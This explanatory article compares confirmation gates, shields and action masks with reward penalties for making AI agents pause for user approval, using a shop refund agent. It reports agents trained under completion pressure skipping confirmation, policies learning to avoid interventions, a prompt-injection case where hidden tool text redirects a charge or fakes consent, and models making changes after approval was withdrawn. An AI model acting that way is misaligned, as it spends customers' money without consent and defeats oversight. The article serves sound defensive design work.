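# Enforced hand-back points for AI agents: shields, action masks and mandatory confirmation compared with learned check-ins

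## What is an enforced hand-back point, and why not simply reward the agent for asking?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, choosing each one based on the results of earlier steps. Some steps, such as paying an invoice, deleting a folder or sending a letter in somebody's name, are for the user to decide. A hand-back point is a moment in a task when the agent must stop and let the user decide before it continues. Developers can train the agent to consult the user at these moments, or they can build the stop into the software around the agent, so that the next step does not run until the user has answered. A stop built into the software is an enforced hand-back point.

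Training an agent to ask often disappoints because of how agents learn. It seems the more natural choice because an agent that knows when to ask needs no barrier.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try actions and learn from the results. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop. The agent observes a state, a description of its current situation, and picks an action. The environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state, and the loop repeats. Nobody tells the agent the correct action, so it has to learn from the rewards, which sometimes arrive long after the actions that earned them.

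Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for a little less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

If the discount factor γ is close to 1, an action that earns no reward now can still be worth taking because it leads to a better state, so pausing to ask a question can in principle be worthwhile. Training adjusts the policy, which is the learned rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Here the policy is usually a neural network.

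The formal version of this set-up is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and the discount γ. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. So if an action is permitted only after the user has said yes, the state has to include that yes. Otherwise the policy must treat the permitted and forbidden cases alike. With a language model, the conversation so far usually supplies this part of the state.

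### The refund agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through its scaffold, the ordinary software that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request that the scaffold run a given function with given arguments. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) calls the whole layer around the model the "harness", while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The difference hardly matters for hand-back points, so this section uses "scaffold" for both. The model never touches a database itself. It proposes an action and the scaffold executes it, so a check can be placed between the two steps.

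One example is a customer-service agent for an online shop that can read orders, write to the customer and issue refunds, but must get the customer's yes before each refund. The example is based on the retail setting in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which was built to test such agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent works on a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders. The shop's rules require the agent to list the details of any cancellation, modification, return or exchange and get an explicit yes before it changes the database.

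That rule exists only as text in the agent's instructions. The function that exchanges delivered items checks that the order exists and has arrived, that the replacement is available, and that the payment method belongs to the customer. It has no parameter for consent, so it runs the same way whether or not the customer has agreed.

### Completion pressure

The scoring has the same gap. In τ-bench, a run earns 1 if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. The database looks the same whether or not the customer confirmed a return, so, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, a run can get a full score even if the agent issued the return without confirmation. This shortcut is tolerable in a test because comparing databases is quick and needs no human judge.

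This problem gets worse when the score becomes the training signal. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, uses the evaluator from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, unchanged. Its reward is a product of yes-or-no checks, so one failed check makes the reward zero. The checks cover database rows, tool arguments and required strings, but not how the agent conducts the conversation. A task may also include a plain-language assertion, for example that the agent confirmed the refund. But each task uses only some of the checks, and if that assertion isn't among them, skipping the confirmation question doesn't lower the reward.

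Completion pressure is the push to finish without pausing that arises when training rewards only finished tasks. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, observed it as a side effect of training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with a reward that checks only the final database. To simulate poor audio, they replaced sentences in the customer's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. When the lost sentence was the customer's "yes", the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead without it 18% of the time. The model trained with fully audible customers went ahead 78% of the time. By the measure in use, the same training had improved the agent, raising its success with audible customers from 46.7% to 53.9%.

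These results come from one small model, and Bao and colleagues give the figures without error bars. The agent may also have had good reason to go ahead, because the simulated customers were cooperative and a lost reply to a request for confirmation was probably a yes. But an agent that guesses the answer is no longer leaving the decision to the customer.

### The price of a skipped question

One remedy is to make the agent's reward depend on whether it asks. In an invented example, completing a task earns a reward of 1. The agent completes 95% of tasks if it skips the question and 85% if it asks, because some customers leave or answer unclearly. A reviewer detects 10% of the skipped questions, and each detection carries a penalty of 0.5.

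- Skipping is worth 0.95 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.90.
- Asking is worth 0.85.

The agent is being fined and still does better by skipping. The break-even penalty is the gap in completion divided by the detection rate, (0.95 − 0.85) / 0.10 = 1.0. A detected omission has to cost as much as a whole completed task earns before asking even draws level. With less detection the figure climbs quickly:

| Share of skipped questions detected | Break-even penalty |
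|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10.0 |

The policy also doesn't move gradually from skipping to asking as the penalty grows. Suppose the agent asks in a share q of its refunds. With a penalty P, its expected reward is 0.85q + (0.95 − 0.10P)(1 − q). This is linear in q, so it has a maximum at q = 0 or q = 1. The best policy never asks at P = 0.99 and always asks at P = 1.01. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar but sharper result for a small optimisation problem, where no size of penalty gives the right answer. The task is to minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. If the limit is replaced with a penalty c·sin x, every c below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit. Every c above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary and makes cos x as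 large as possible.

For refunds, the domain rule requires the agent to always ask, so the jump itself does no harm. But it is hard to know which side of the jump a given penalty falls on, because the break-even point depends on two completion rates and a detection rate, all of which drift. If customers grow impatient and asking lowers the completion rate by 20 points instead of 10, the break-even penalty doubles to 2.0, and a penalty of 1.5 that used to work now trains the agent to skip asking.

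Setting the penalty very high, at 100 for example, can backfire because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they also flag 2% of the conversations in which the agent did ask, perhaps because the customer answered "go on then" and the reviewer did not count that as a yes. Asking is then worth 0.85 − 0.02P, which is negative for any penalty P above 42.5, so the best policy is to issue no refunds at all. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that penalty methods often need large or problem-dependent coefficients, which can make behaviour overly conservative. In this example, any penalty between 1.25 and 42.5 makes asking the best policy, and a careful team could choose one in that wide range. If reviewers flag proper conversations as often as improper ones, however, no penalty makes asking the best policy.

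Rewarding an agent for asking, instead of penalising it for not asking, also has a problem. In a separate experiment on booking tasks, Bao and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for any move that repaired a gap in the conversation, such as asking for missing information, but the agent's behaviour did not change. Their training method compares groups of runs of the same task, and in only 6.6% of those groups the bonus added something that the task reward had not already supplied. More than a third of the bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message. These questions asked for information, so the result only partly applies to requests for consent, but it shows how easily a reward for asking can go to the wrong questions.

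Training can still teach an agent to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both the share of an agent's questions that were relevant and the share of real obstacles they uncovered, on tasks outside the training set. But the benchmark's designers have a list of the obstacles in each task, so they can count every omission in the reward, while the shop in the example detects only one in ten.

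Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the requirement as a constraint, with a coefficient that rises during training for as long as the agent violates it. The shop would then not have to guess P. It would still have to count violations, and if the count missed nine in ten, the coefficient would stop rising far too early. Their other objection to fixed penalties, perhaps the more serious one, concerns accountability. Someone can loosen a hard requirement by lowering a coefficient, and the change will look like ordinary tuning.

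### Three places to enforce the pause

A confirmation gate is a rule in the scaffold that holds a tool call until the user approves it. When the model proposes a refund, the scaffold shows the customer the order and the amount, and runs the function only if the customer says yes. The gate reduces the share of refunds issued without approval from 1 − q to zero, so that share no longer depends on the penalty, the detection rate or either completion rate.

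The gate works only if it recognises every call that moves money, there is no other route to the money, and the yes comes from the customer. It doesn't stop customers from leaving, so completion still drops to roughly 85%. It also doesn't change the policy's preferences. A model trained under completion pressure will keep proposing refunds without asking, so the scaffold has to keep holding them.

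A developer can enforce a pause in three places, the outermost being a gate and the innermost action selection. At action selection, an action mask lists forbidden actions, and the software sets their probabilities to zero before the policy chooses. For example, a policy might give a refund a probability of 0.6, a question to the customer 0.3 and another look at the order 0.1. If no approval is on record, the mask removes the refund and rescales the question to 0.75 and the look-up to 0.25, so the refund is never proposed.

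A developer can place a shield between the policy and its environment to check each action against a formal specification and remove or replace those that would violate it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for the shield. It can come before the policy and supply a list of safe actions, which makes it work as a mask. It can also come after the policy and correct the chosen action only if it is unsafe. For example, if the policy picks the refund before getting a yes, the shield substitutes the question. The specification has to be a safety specification, a formal statement that something must never happen. "No refund before a yes" qualifies because once an unapproved refund has gone out, nothing later in the conversation can undo the violation.

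The confirmation gate sits even further outside the model and doesn't need access to the policy's probabilities, so it is the natural choice for a language model rented from another company. Gates in the scaffold can also check domain rules other than confirmation. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which the agent offered to refund $989.70 for a tablet to a customer's Mastercard, and the customer agreed. But the customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. The scaffold blocked the proposed database change despite the customer's consent and returned the reason to the model.

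Masks, shields and gates can all make what happens differ from what the policy would have done, and the policy may keep learning under those conditions. If the pause is always imposed from outside, the policy may never learn when to pause, and it is unclear how it would behave once the gate is removed. It may also learn to avoid the checkpoint. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this depends on the learning algorithm, since some algorithms ignore such interventions altogether, while others produce policies that go to some lengths to avoid the ones that lower their reward. Enforcement still has to be compared with a check-in disposition, a learned tendency to stop and consult the user without being forced to, which might catch cases that nobody thought to put behind a gate.

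## How do shields and action masks force a pause?

Engineers compute a shield before the agent takes its first step. They use a rule that the agent must never break and a rough model of what can happen around it to list the actions allowed in every situation. The refund agent needs only a tiny shield. The procedure is easier to follow in Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a hot-water tank, where the shield has to look ahead.

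### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

An agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre tank and learns to save energy. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. Whatever the agent learns, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

Engineers first write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The ban on overflowing is G(level < 100). The wear rule for closing the valve is

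G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. Both formulas are safety specifications, like the ban on unapproved refunds, because no later step can repair a violation.

An algorithm then translates the formulas into a safety automaton, a set of states with fixed transitions between them. The automaton reads one observation and one action per step and enters an error state as soon as the history breaks the specification. For the wear rule, its states only need to record how recently the valve moved.

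A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the water level can change when the valve is open or closed, which the first automaton does not cover. The abstraction can be coarse, but it must allow everything the real tank might do.

Pairing the states of the two automata gives a game between the agent and an opponent that represents the environment. In each round, the opponent picks an observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the specification reaches its error state while the opponent has followed the abstraction. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

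Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, however the opponent plays. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which works backwards from the error states. It marks these as dangerous, then adds every state in which the opponent can answer any action by the agent with a move that leads to danger, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

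The unmarked states form the winning region, and in each of them the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule by itself, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield forces the valve open by allowing no other action.

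Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it gives the policy this list in advance, and post-posed if it corrects the policy's choice afterwards. A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues mention masked versions of two common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. During training, however, overwriting actions can slow exploration and obscure the link between an action and its reward.

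### The refund rule as an automaton

For the online shop, the rule is "no refund of x until the customer has confirmed x", and each refund uses up its confirmation. Here x has to include the order, the amount and the payment method. If x were only an order number, a yes to $20 would also cover a refund of $200. In temporal logic the rule becomes

(¬refund W yes) ∧ G(refund → X(¬refund W yes)),

where ¬ means "not" and W is the "weak until": there is no refund before a yes, and if no yes ever comes, there is no refund at all. The second half restarts the rule after every refund.

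Suppose the agent can read the order, ask the customer or issue the refund, and that the customer's latest message arrives before each action. The automaton then needs two ordinary states and an error state:

| State | Customer's latest message | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | no yes to x | read or ask | Unconfirmed |
| Unconfirmed | no yes to x | refund | Error |
| Unconfirmed | yes to x | read or ask | Confirmed |
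| Unconfirmed | yes to x | refund | Unconfirmed |
| Confirmed | anything | read or ask | Confirmed |
| Confirmed | anything | refund | Unconfirmed |

The rule in the table doesn't cover withdrawal, so a customer who says yes and then "actually, wait" stays in the Confirmed state. Fixing this requires another kind of message, "withdrawn", that leads back to Unconfirmed.

The game is trivial to solve. The abstraction lets the customer say anything at any time, and reading and asking never lead to the error state, so the winning region contains both ordinary states. As long as the customer has not said yes, the list of allowed actions is "read, ask". Unlike the tank example, this one requires no looking ahead. The finished shield is one stored bit and one if-statement, which an ordinary programmer would have written without any game theory. The formal treatment is useful because it makes clear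 what such a check guarantees.

### What the proofs guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is correct, meaning that no run of agent, shield and environment together breaks the specification. The shield also never deadlocks, because every state in the winning region has some action that keeps the system in the region whatever the environment does, so the list of allowed actions is never empty.

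Their other result is minimal interference. The shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the engineers' abstraction, taking that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

These results assume that the environment is a Markov decision process and that the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. If the real tank does something outside the abstraction, such as springing a leak, that counts as a win for the agent in the game, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the winning region is empty, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements if possible.

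The learner must also have access to the shield's state, which here is the bit that records a valid yes. A preemptive shield or a mask provides much the same information through the list of allowed actions. If a post-posed shield corrects a policy that lacks the bit, refunds stay safe, but the standard argument that learning converges no longer applies. That argument treats the shield and the environment as one larger decision process, and it holds only if the policy can distinguish that process's states.

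The shop's abstraction allows every possible customer, so the assumption that usually causes trouble holds automatically. The risk is instead in the labels, because software has to decide whether "go on then" counts as a yes to x, and the proof doesn't cover whether that label matches what the customer meant. Like a gate, the shield also stops only the actions that somebody has listed as refunds, so it might let store credit through.

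The refund shield is stateful because it has to remember an earlier approval. For stateful shields, it is less obvious that a safe action always exists, a property called realizability. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that engineers can check realizability for stateful shields too, and applies this to requirements such as not moving in loops.

### Blocking a refund does not make the agent ask

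An agent that rereads the same order for ever satisfies the refund rule, because the automaton stays in Unconfirmed and never reaches the error state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) warns of the same outcome in driving, where an overcautious safety check leaves a car with only trivial safe actions, such as standing still at the side of the road for ever.

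Replacing the weak until with the ordinary one, U, would not help, because no shield could then exist. The formula "¬refund U yes" also requires that a yes comes eventually, and only the customer can give it. In the game, the opponent can withhold the yes in every round, so the agent has no winning strategy.

The agent controls whether it asks, so the rule could instead require it to ask eventually. This is a liveness property, which says that something good must happen at some point. No finite history violates it, since an agent that has read the order a thousand times might still ask on the next step. Shields work poorly for such properties. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that safety specifications have a unique most permissive controller, while liveness specifications do not. For the refund agent, a controller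 that allows at most ten look-ups before the question meets the requirement, and so does one that allows at most eleven, or a million. Each is more permissive than the one before, and a controller that permitted everything they permit would let the agent keep reading for ever.

Adding a deadline solves the problem. "The agent asks within three steps of opening the case" is a safety specification, because once three steps pass without a question, the violation can't be undone. Könighofer and colleagues give a similar example: "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes". The automaton now counts steps, and when only one remains, the list of allowed actions contains only "ask". The same mechanism opened the tank's valve and, in another of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, made a submarine in the Atari game Seaquest surface before its oxygen ran out.

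Even then, the agent has only asked. In this example, asking ends its turn, so it has to wait for the reply. An agent that can keep working while a question is open needs an extra "waiting" state in which waiting is the only allowed action. Without that state, the shield still protects the money, but the agent doesn't stop, so there is no hand-back point.

### What a mask does to the probabilities

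An action mask applies the list inside the policy. The network gives each action a a score l(a), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

The masked version sums over only the allowed actions and gives every other action a probability of zero. In practice, the software replaces each forbidden action's logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, and then applies the ordinary softmax (Huang and Ontañón, 2020, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*).

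A policy shaped by pressure to complete tasks might assign logits of 3 to the refund, 1 to reading and 0 to asking. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities without a mask are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Masking the refund removes its exponential and leaves a sum of 3.72, which raises the probability of reading to 0.73 and of asking to 0.27.

After masking, the odds of reading rather than asking are still 2.72 to 1. If the logits stay the same, the agent reads the order 2.7 times on average before it asks. If the logit for reading were 5, it would read about 148 times. If the software always takes the most probable action instead of sampling, the agent never asks. To force the pause, the mask must remove every action except "ask".

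The effect on learning follows from the same formula. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, raise the probability of a chosen action in proportion to how well things turned out. The direction of the update for logit i, after action a, is

1 − π(i) if i is the chosen action, and −π(i) if it is not.

Suppose the agent asks and the outcome is good. The updates are then proportional to these numbers:

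| | Refund | Read | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −0.84 | −0.11 | +0.96 |
| Refund masked | 0 | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Everything except "ask" masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a mask, a successful question sharply lowers the refund's score. With the refund masked, the software replaces its score with a constant, so the score doesn't affect the probabilities and its gradient is zero. In the last row, the chosen action already has a probability of 1, so the choice produces no learning, which matters if somebody later removes the mask.

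Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, because in each state the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. However, *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training penalizes allowed actions that turn out badly but not forbidden ones. If customers often leave after the question, the score for "ask" falls and the score for the blocked refund stays at 3, apart from indirect changes through weights that the actions share.

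The usual alternative to masking is to leave every action open and penalise the forbidden ones. Huang and Ontañón compared the two approaches in a small strategy game about harvesting resources. On the largest map, only 2 of the 576 squares the agent could select held a usable unit. With masking, the average return was 40 on all four map sizes. With penalties, the best setting also reached 40 on the smallest map, but no setting got above 1 on the larger ones. A penalty of 1 on the smallest map produced an agent that made no invalid selections but earned no reward, much as a very high fine leads the refund agent to issue no refunds. Each average comes from only four training runs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A refund agent has far fewer invalid choices, so it would probably gain less from masking.

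Penalties may have another drawback for actions that are forbidden now and permitted later, such as refunds. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that updates against invalid actions spread through the features a network shares between states, and exponentially suppress valid actions in states the agent hasn't visited yet. Early in training the agent sees many conversations without a yes and few with one, so penalties for refunding without a yes could teach it to hold back refunds even when it has one. A mask avoids this because it sends no update to the blocked action's score.

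### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues group methods that guarantee safety according to how they handle an unsafe action. Replacement swaps it for a safe one, either drawn at random from the allowed actions or supplied by a fixed fallback. Projection swaps it for the closest safe action. Masking keeps the policy from proposing it.

Projection needs a measure of distance. If the shop caps refunds at $50 and the agent proposes $80, projection yields $50. But it makes no sense to ask whether reading an order or asking a question is closer to a refund, so projection has nothing to offer for a choice between these three actions. The other methods all apply, and with logits of 3, 1 and 0 they give the following probabilities for the executed action before the customer has agreed:

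| Method | Refund | Read | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mask the refund | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Replace it with a random allowed action | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Replace it with "ask" | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Mask everything except "ask" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last four rows all satisfy the refund rule but differ in how often the customer gets a question, which the rule doesn't specify. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield replaces a forbidden action with an arbitrary allowed one fixed in advance, so a shield that replaces every premature refund with another look at the order is as correct as one that replaces it with a question. In their refinement, the policy ranks the actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked allowed one, which would make this agent read the order every time. Whoever builds the shield therefore has to deliberately choose "ask" as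 the substitute.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten runs each. The unprotected agents broke the safety limits during training, even after their performance had levelled off, but the protected ones never did. On the drone task, replacement gave the highest average reward of the three methods and intervened least.

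They also varied what the agent learned from after an intervention. Recording the proposed action and subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward worked best for both replacement and projection. Protected agents trained this way outperformed even the unprotected average. Recording the executed action instead helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because some algorithms assume that their training data comes from their own current policy. These results are hard to reconcile with Könighofer and colleagues' more recent advice to tie the reward to the action that the shield chose, but they are the better guide for replacement.

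The ranking may not carry over well to hand-back points. A drone's thrust is continuous, and Krasowski and colleagues had to devise their own, rather restrictive, form of masking for continuous actions. They describe masking of discrete actions as particularly easy to implement and report that it performs well. Their benchmark also has no action like asking a question, whose value depends on someone's answer.

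### Shields that tolerate some risk

The shields described so far forbid an action if there is any chance that it leads to a violation. This rule is too strict when confirmations are unreliable. For example, if speech recognition occasionally turns a "no" into a "yes", every refund carries some risk of a violation, so the shield never allows one.

Probabilistic shields set a limit instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

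risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′,

where V(s′) is the probability of a later violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows a if its risk is at most a threshold δ. Suppose the chance that the customer didn't agree is 0.1% after a typed "yes" and 4% after a mumbled one. With δ at 1%, the refund goes through in the first case, and in the second the agent has to get a clearer answer.

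A fixed threshold can leave the agent with no allowed action, in which case Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the least risky actions available. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, avoid the problem with a relative threshold, which allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest option. At δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk. They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, computing the shield during play by looking 15 steps ahead. The shielded player never lost through a collision and won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for an unshielded one. The relative threshold does not help with confirmations, because asking never issues an unapproved refund. The lowest risk is therefore zero, as is any multiple of it, so the shield again blocks every refund that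 carries any risk.

Small risks also add up. If the agent makes 20 refunds in a day and each has a 1% chance of lacking real consent, the chance of at least one unapproved refund is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, even though each refund stayed within the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard probabilistic shields give no guarantee about the total risk.

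They also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without ever interfering with a policy that already meets it. In their example, a coin toss leads to one of two situations, each with a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the acceptable probability of disaster is one half. A policy that takes the disastrous action after only one of the two outcomes stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it after both always ends in disaster. After heads, the shield has no way to determine what the policy would have done after tails. If it permits the disastrous action in both situations, it allows the policy that always ends in disaster, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that was acceptable.

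Heck and colleagues settle for shields that are safe and cannot be made more permissive without losing safety. They build these shields gradually, from logs of past behaviour or during operation, which can take a large amount of data. A shop that wants to limit the whole day's risk needs a shield that keeps a running account, because checking each refund in isolation cannot enforce that limit.

All these calculations depend on having the right probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) gives a strict guarantee during training and use if the safety-relevant probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) relaxes this condition by using a set of possible probabilities, which can be estimated from samples. A shop could use the second approach if it knew only that its speech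 recognition mishears between 1% and 3% of refusals.

### Changing rules and ready-made tools

A shop has several domain rules, and they change. Computing a new shield for every combination is impractical, since ten rules that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per rule in advance, then combine the shields for the rules that apply while the agent is running. At first, the combined shield allows only actions that every individual shield allows.

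This intersection can be empty even if each rule is harmless by itself. For example, one rule might require a question within three steps of opening a case, while another forbids messages to customers at night. A case opened late in the evening may reach its third step after the ban begins. The agent then has no permitted action, because the first rule allows only the question and the second forbids it. The algorithm therefore removes such dead ends and the actions that could lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has at least one permitted action. Here, it would stop the agent from opening cases shortly before the ban. Corsi and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that discover obstacles as they move. Each adjustment took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long.

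Confirmation rules are easier to combine. A shop with 1,000 orders needs 1,000 copies of the two-state automaton, one for each refund x, but every copy allows reading and asking, so the agent always has an action that all the rules permit. The software only has to store 1,000 bits and look up the one for the proposed refund.

Until recently, users of shields also had to connect the verification software to the training code by hand. Pranger and Könighofer's library, tempestpy, does this for Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a threshold. The library computes the risks once before training and passes the result to the learning algorithm as a mask. In a demonstration on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, shielded agents reached a high reward early with only a few accidents, while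 unshielded ones kept falling in throughout training. The library computes its shields from models that list every state, so it only works for small problems. A confirmation rule is easily small enough, but a language-model agent can put almost anything into the arguments of a tool call, so developers usually place the check in the scaffold instead.

A blocked action is also more useful if the people involved can find out why the shield blocked it. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that generates small decision trees while the agent runs, showing which actions are allowed in the current situation and why the others aren't. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields they explain. For the refund rule, the tree would have a single branch that checks whether there is an unused approval for this refund.

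## How is confirmation enforced around language-model agents, and what does it cost in completed tasks?

The refund rule needs only one stored bit, which records whether the customer has said yes. With a language-model agent, most of the work is keeping that bit accurate. The scaffold has to prevent the model from setting the bit and clear it once the customer's agreement no longer applies.

### One refund, from proposal to payment

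Suppose the agent proposes to refund $80 for an order to the customer's Visa card and has not asked first. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate that would handle the call roughly as follows:

1. The scaffold intercepts the call before it reaches the refund function and treats it as an untrusted request.
2. An adapter, a piece of software written for this shop, reads the shop's database and looks up the facts that the domain rules depend on, such as who owns the order and how they paid.
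3. The gate checks the call against the rules. The order and the card are in order, but no confirmation is on record, so the gate denies the call and the function does not run.
4. The agent receives the name of the rule it broke and a hint to ask the customer.
5. A confirmation screen outside the model's control shows the customer the order, the amount and the card, and the scaffold stores the answer.
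6. The agent submits the call again. The gate checks it against current data, finds a matching approval and admits it.
7. The gate records that the refund is under way, runs the function and then records the outcome.

The first entry in step 7 matters when the payment service doesn't respond and nobody knows whether the money was sent. LeanGuard keeps the entry open, so the agent can't use the same approval to send the money again. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes retrying with a key derived from the approval record, which lets the payment service recognise the second request as a repeat.

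Other gates hold the call instead of denying it, and run it as soon as the user agrees. The agent then doesn't have to resubmit the call, which agents often fail to do. But the facts may have changed since the agent proposed it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) reports in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, executes every pending action once the user confirms, without rechecking the outside world.

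### Why the agent cannot vouch for the customer

In an example of prompt injection from Sankar and colleagues, text hidden in a tool's output tells a retail agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. Without a gate, the agent does so without asking the customer. The hidden text could also say that the customer has already approved the charge, so if the gate accepted the model's report of an approval, anyone able to put text in front of the model could fake one. LeanGuard therefore takes facts only from the shop's records and confirmations only from the confirmation screen.

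An agent can also be wrong about consent when nobody is attacking it. The model that Bao and colleagues trained usually went ahead after an inaudible reply. A gate that relied on the model's report of consent would have let it go ahead on the same guesses.

The gate must also be the only way to carry out the action, so it holds the password or key that the action requires, and the agent does not. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this credential confinement. They point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and networks, but typically run commands where the agent can reach the user's credentials. An agent that can reach the credential for merging code can call the merge function directly, even if no approval has been recorded.

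### What a yes covers

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product executed something that the approval did not cover. In Cursor, for example, hidden arguments ran along with the command that the user had approved on the screen. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In OpenClaw, for example, a user's approval of a script remained valid after somebody rewrote the script.

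LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one action with its exact arguments, the record it affects, the state of the relevant data and the details shown to the customer. Approval for $80 on a Visa card can't authorise $200 or another card. LeanGuard accepts each confirmation only once, and rejects it if the customer has withdrawn it or if it refers to outdated data. When a reviewer edits a request, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues stores fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and lets only the edited version run.

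All these conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose the customer approves a refund while the order is at version 7. The order changes to version 8, the customer approves again, and then withdraws the second approval. A careless gate might check separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval refers to version 8. Both checks succeed, one because of the first approval and the other because of the second, and the gate pays out although no live approval covers the order as it now stands. In logical notation, the careless gate checks

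∀c ∃J: approval J satisfies condition c,

whereas Santos-Grueiro requires

∃J ∀c: approval J satisfies condition c.

Santos-Grueiro also withdrew approvals immediately before the first database change in three τ-bench tasks, without warning the agents. Only a check at execution could have caught the withdrawal. Without such a check, four of the five models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made the unauthorised change in every run, and τ-bench still scored all of these runs as full successes. A gate that checked the approval in the same step as the database change blocked all the unauthorised changes.

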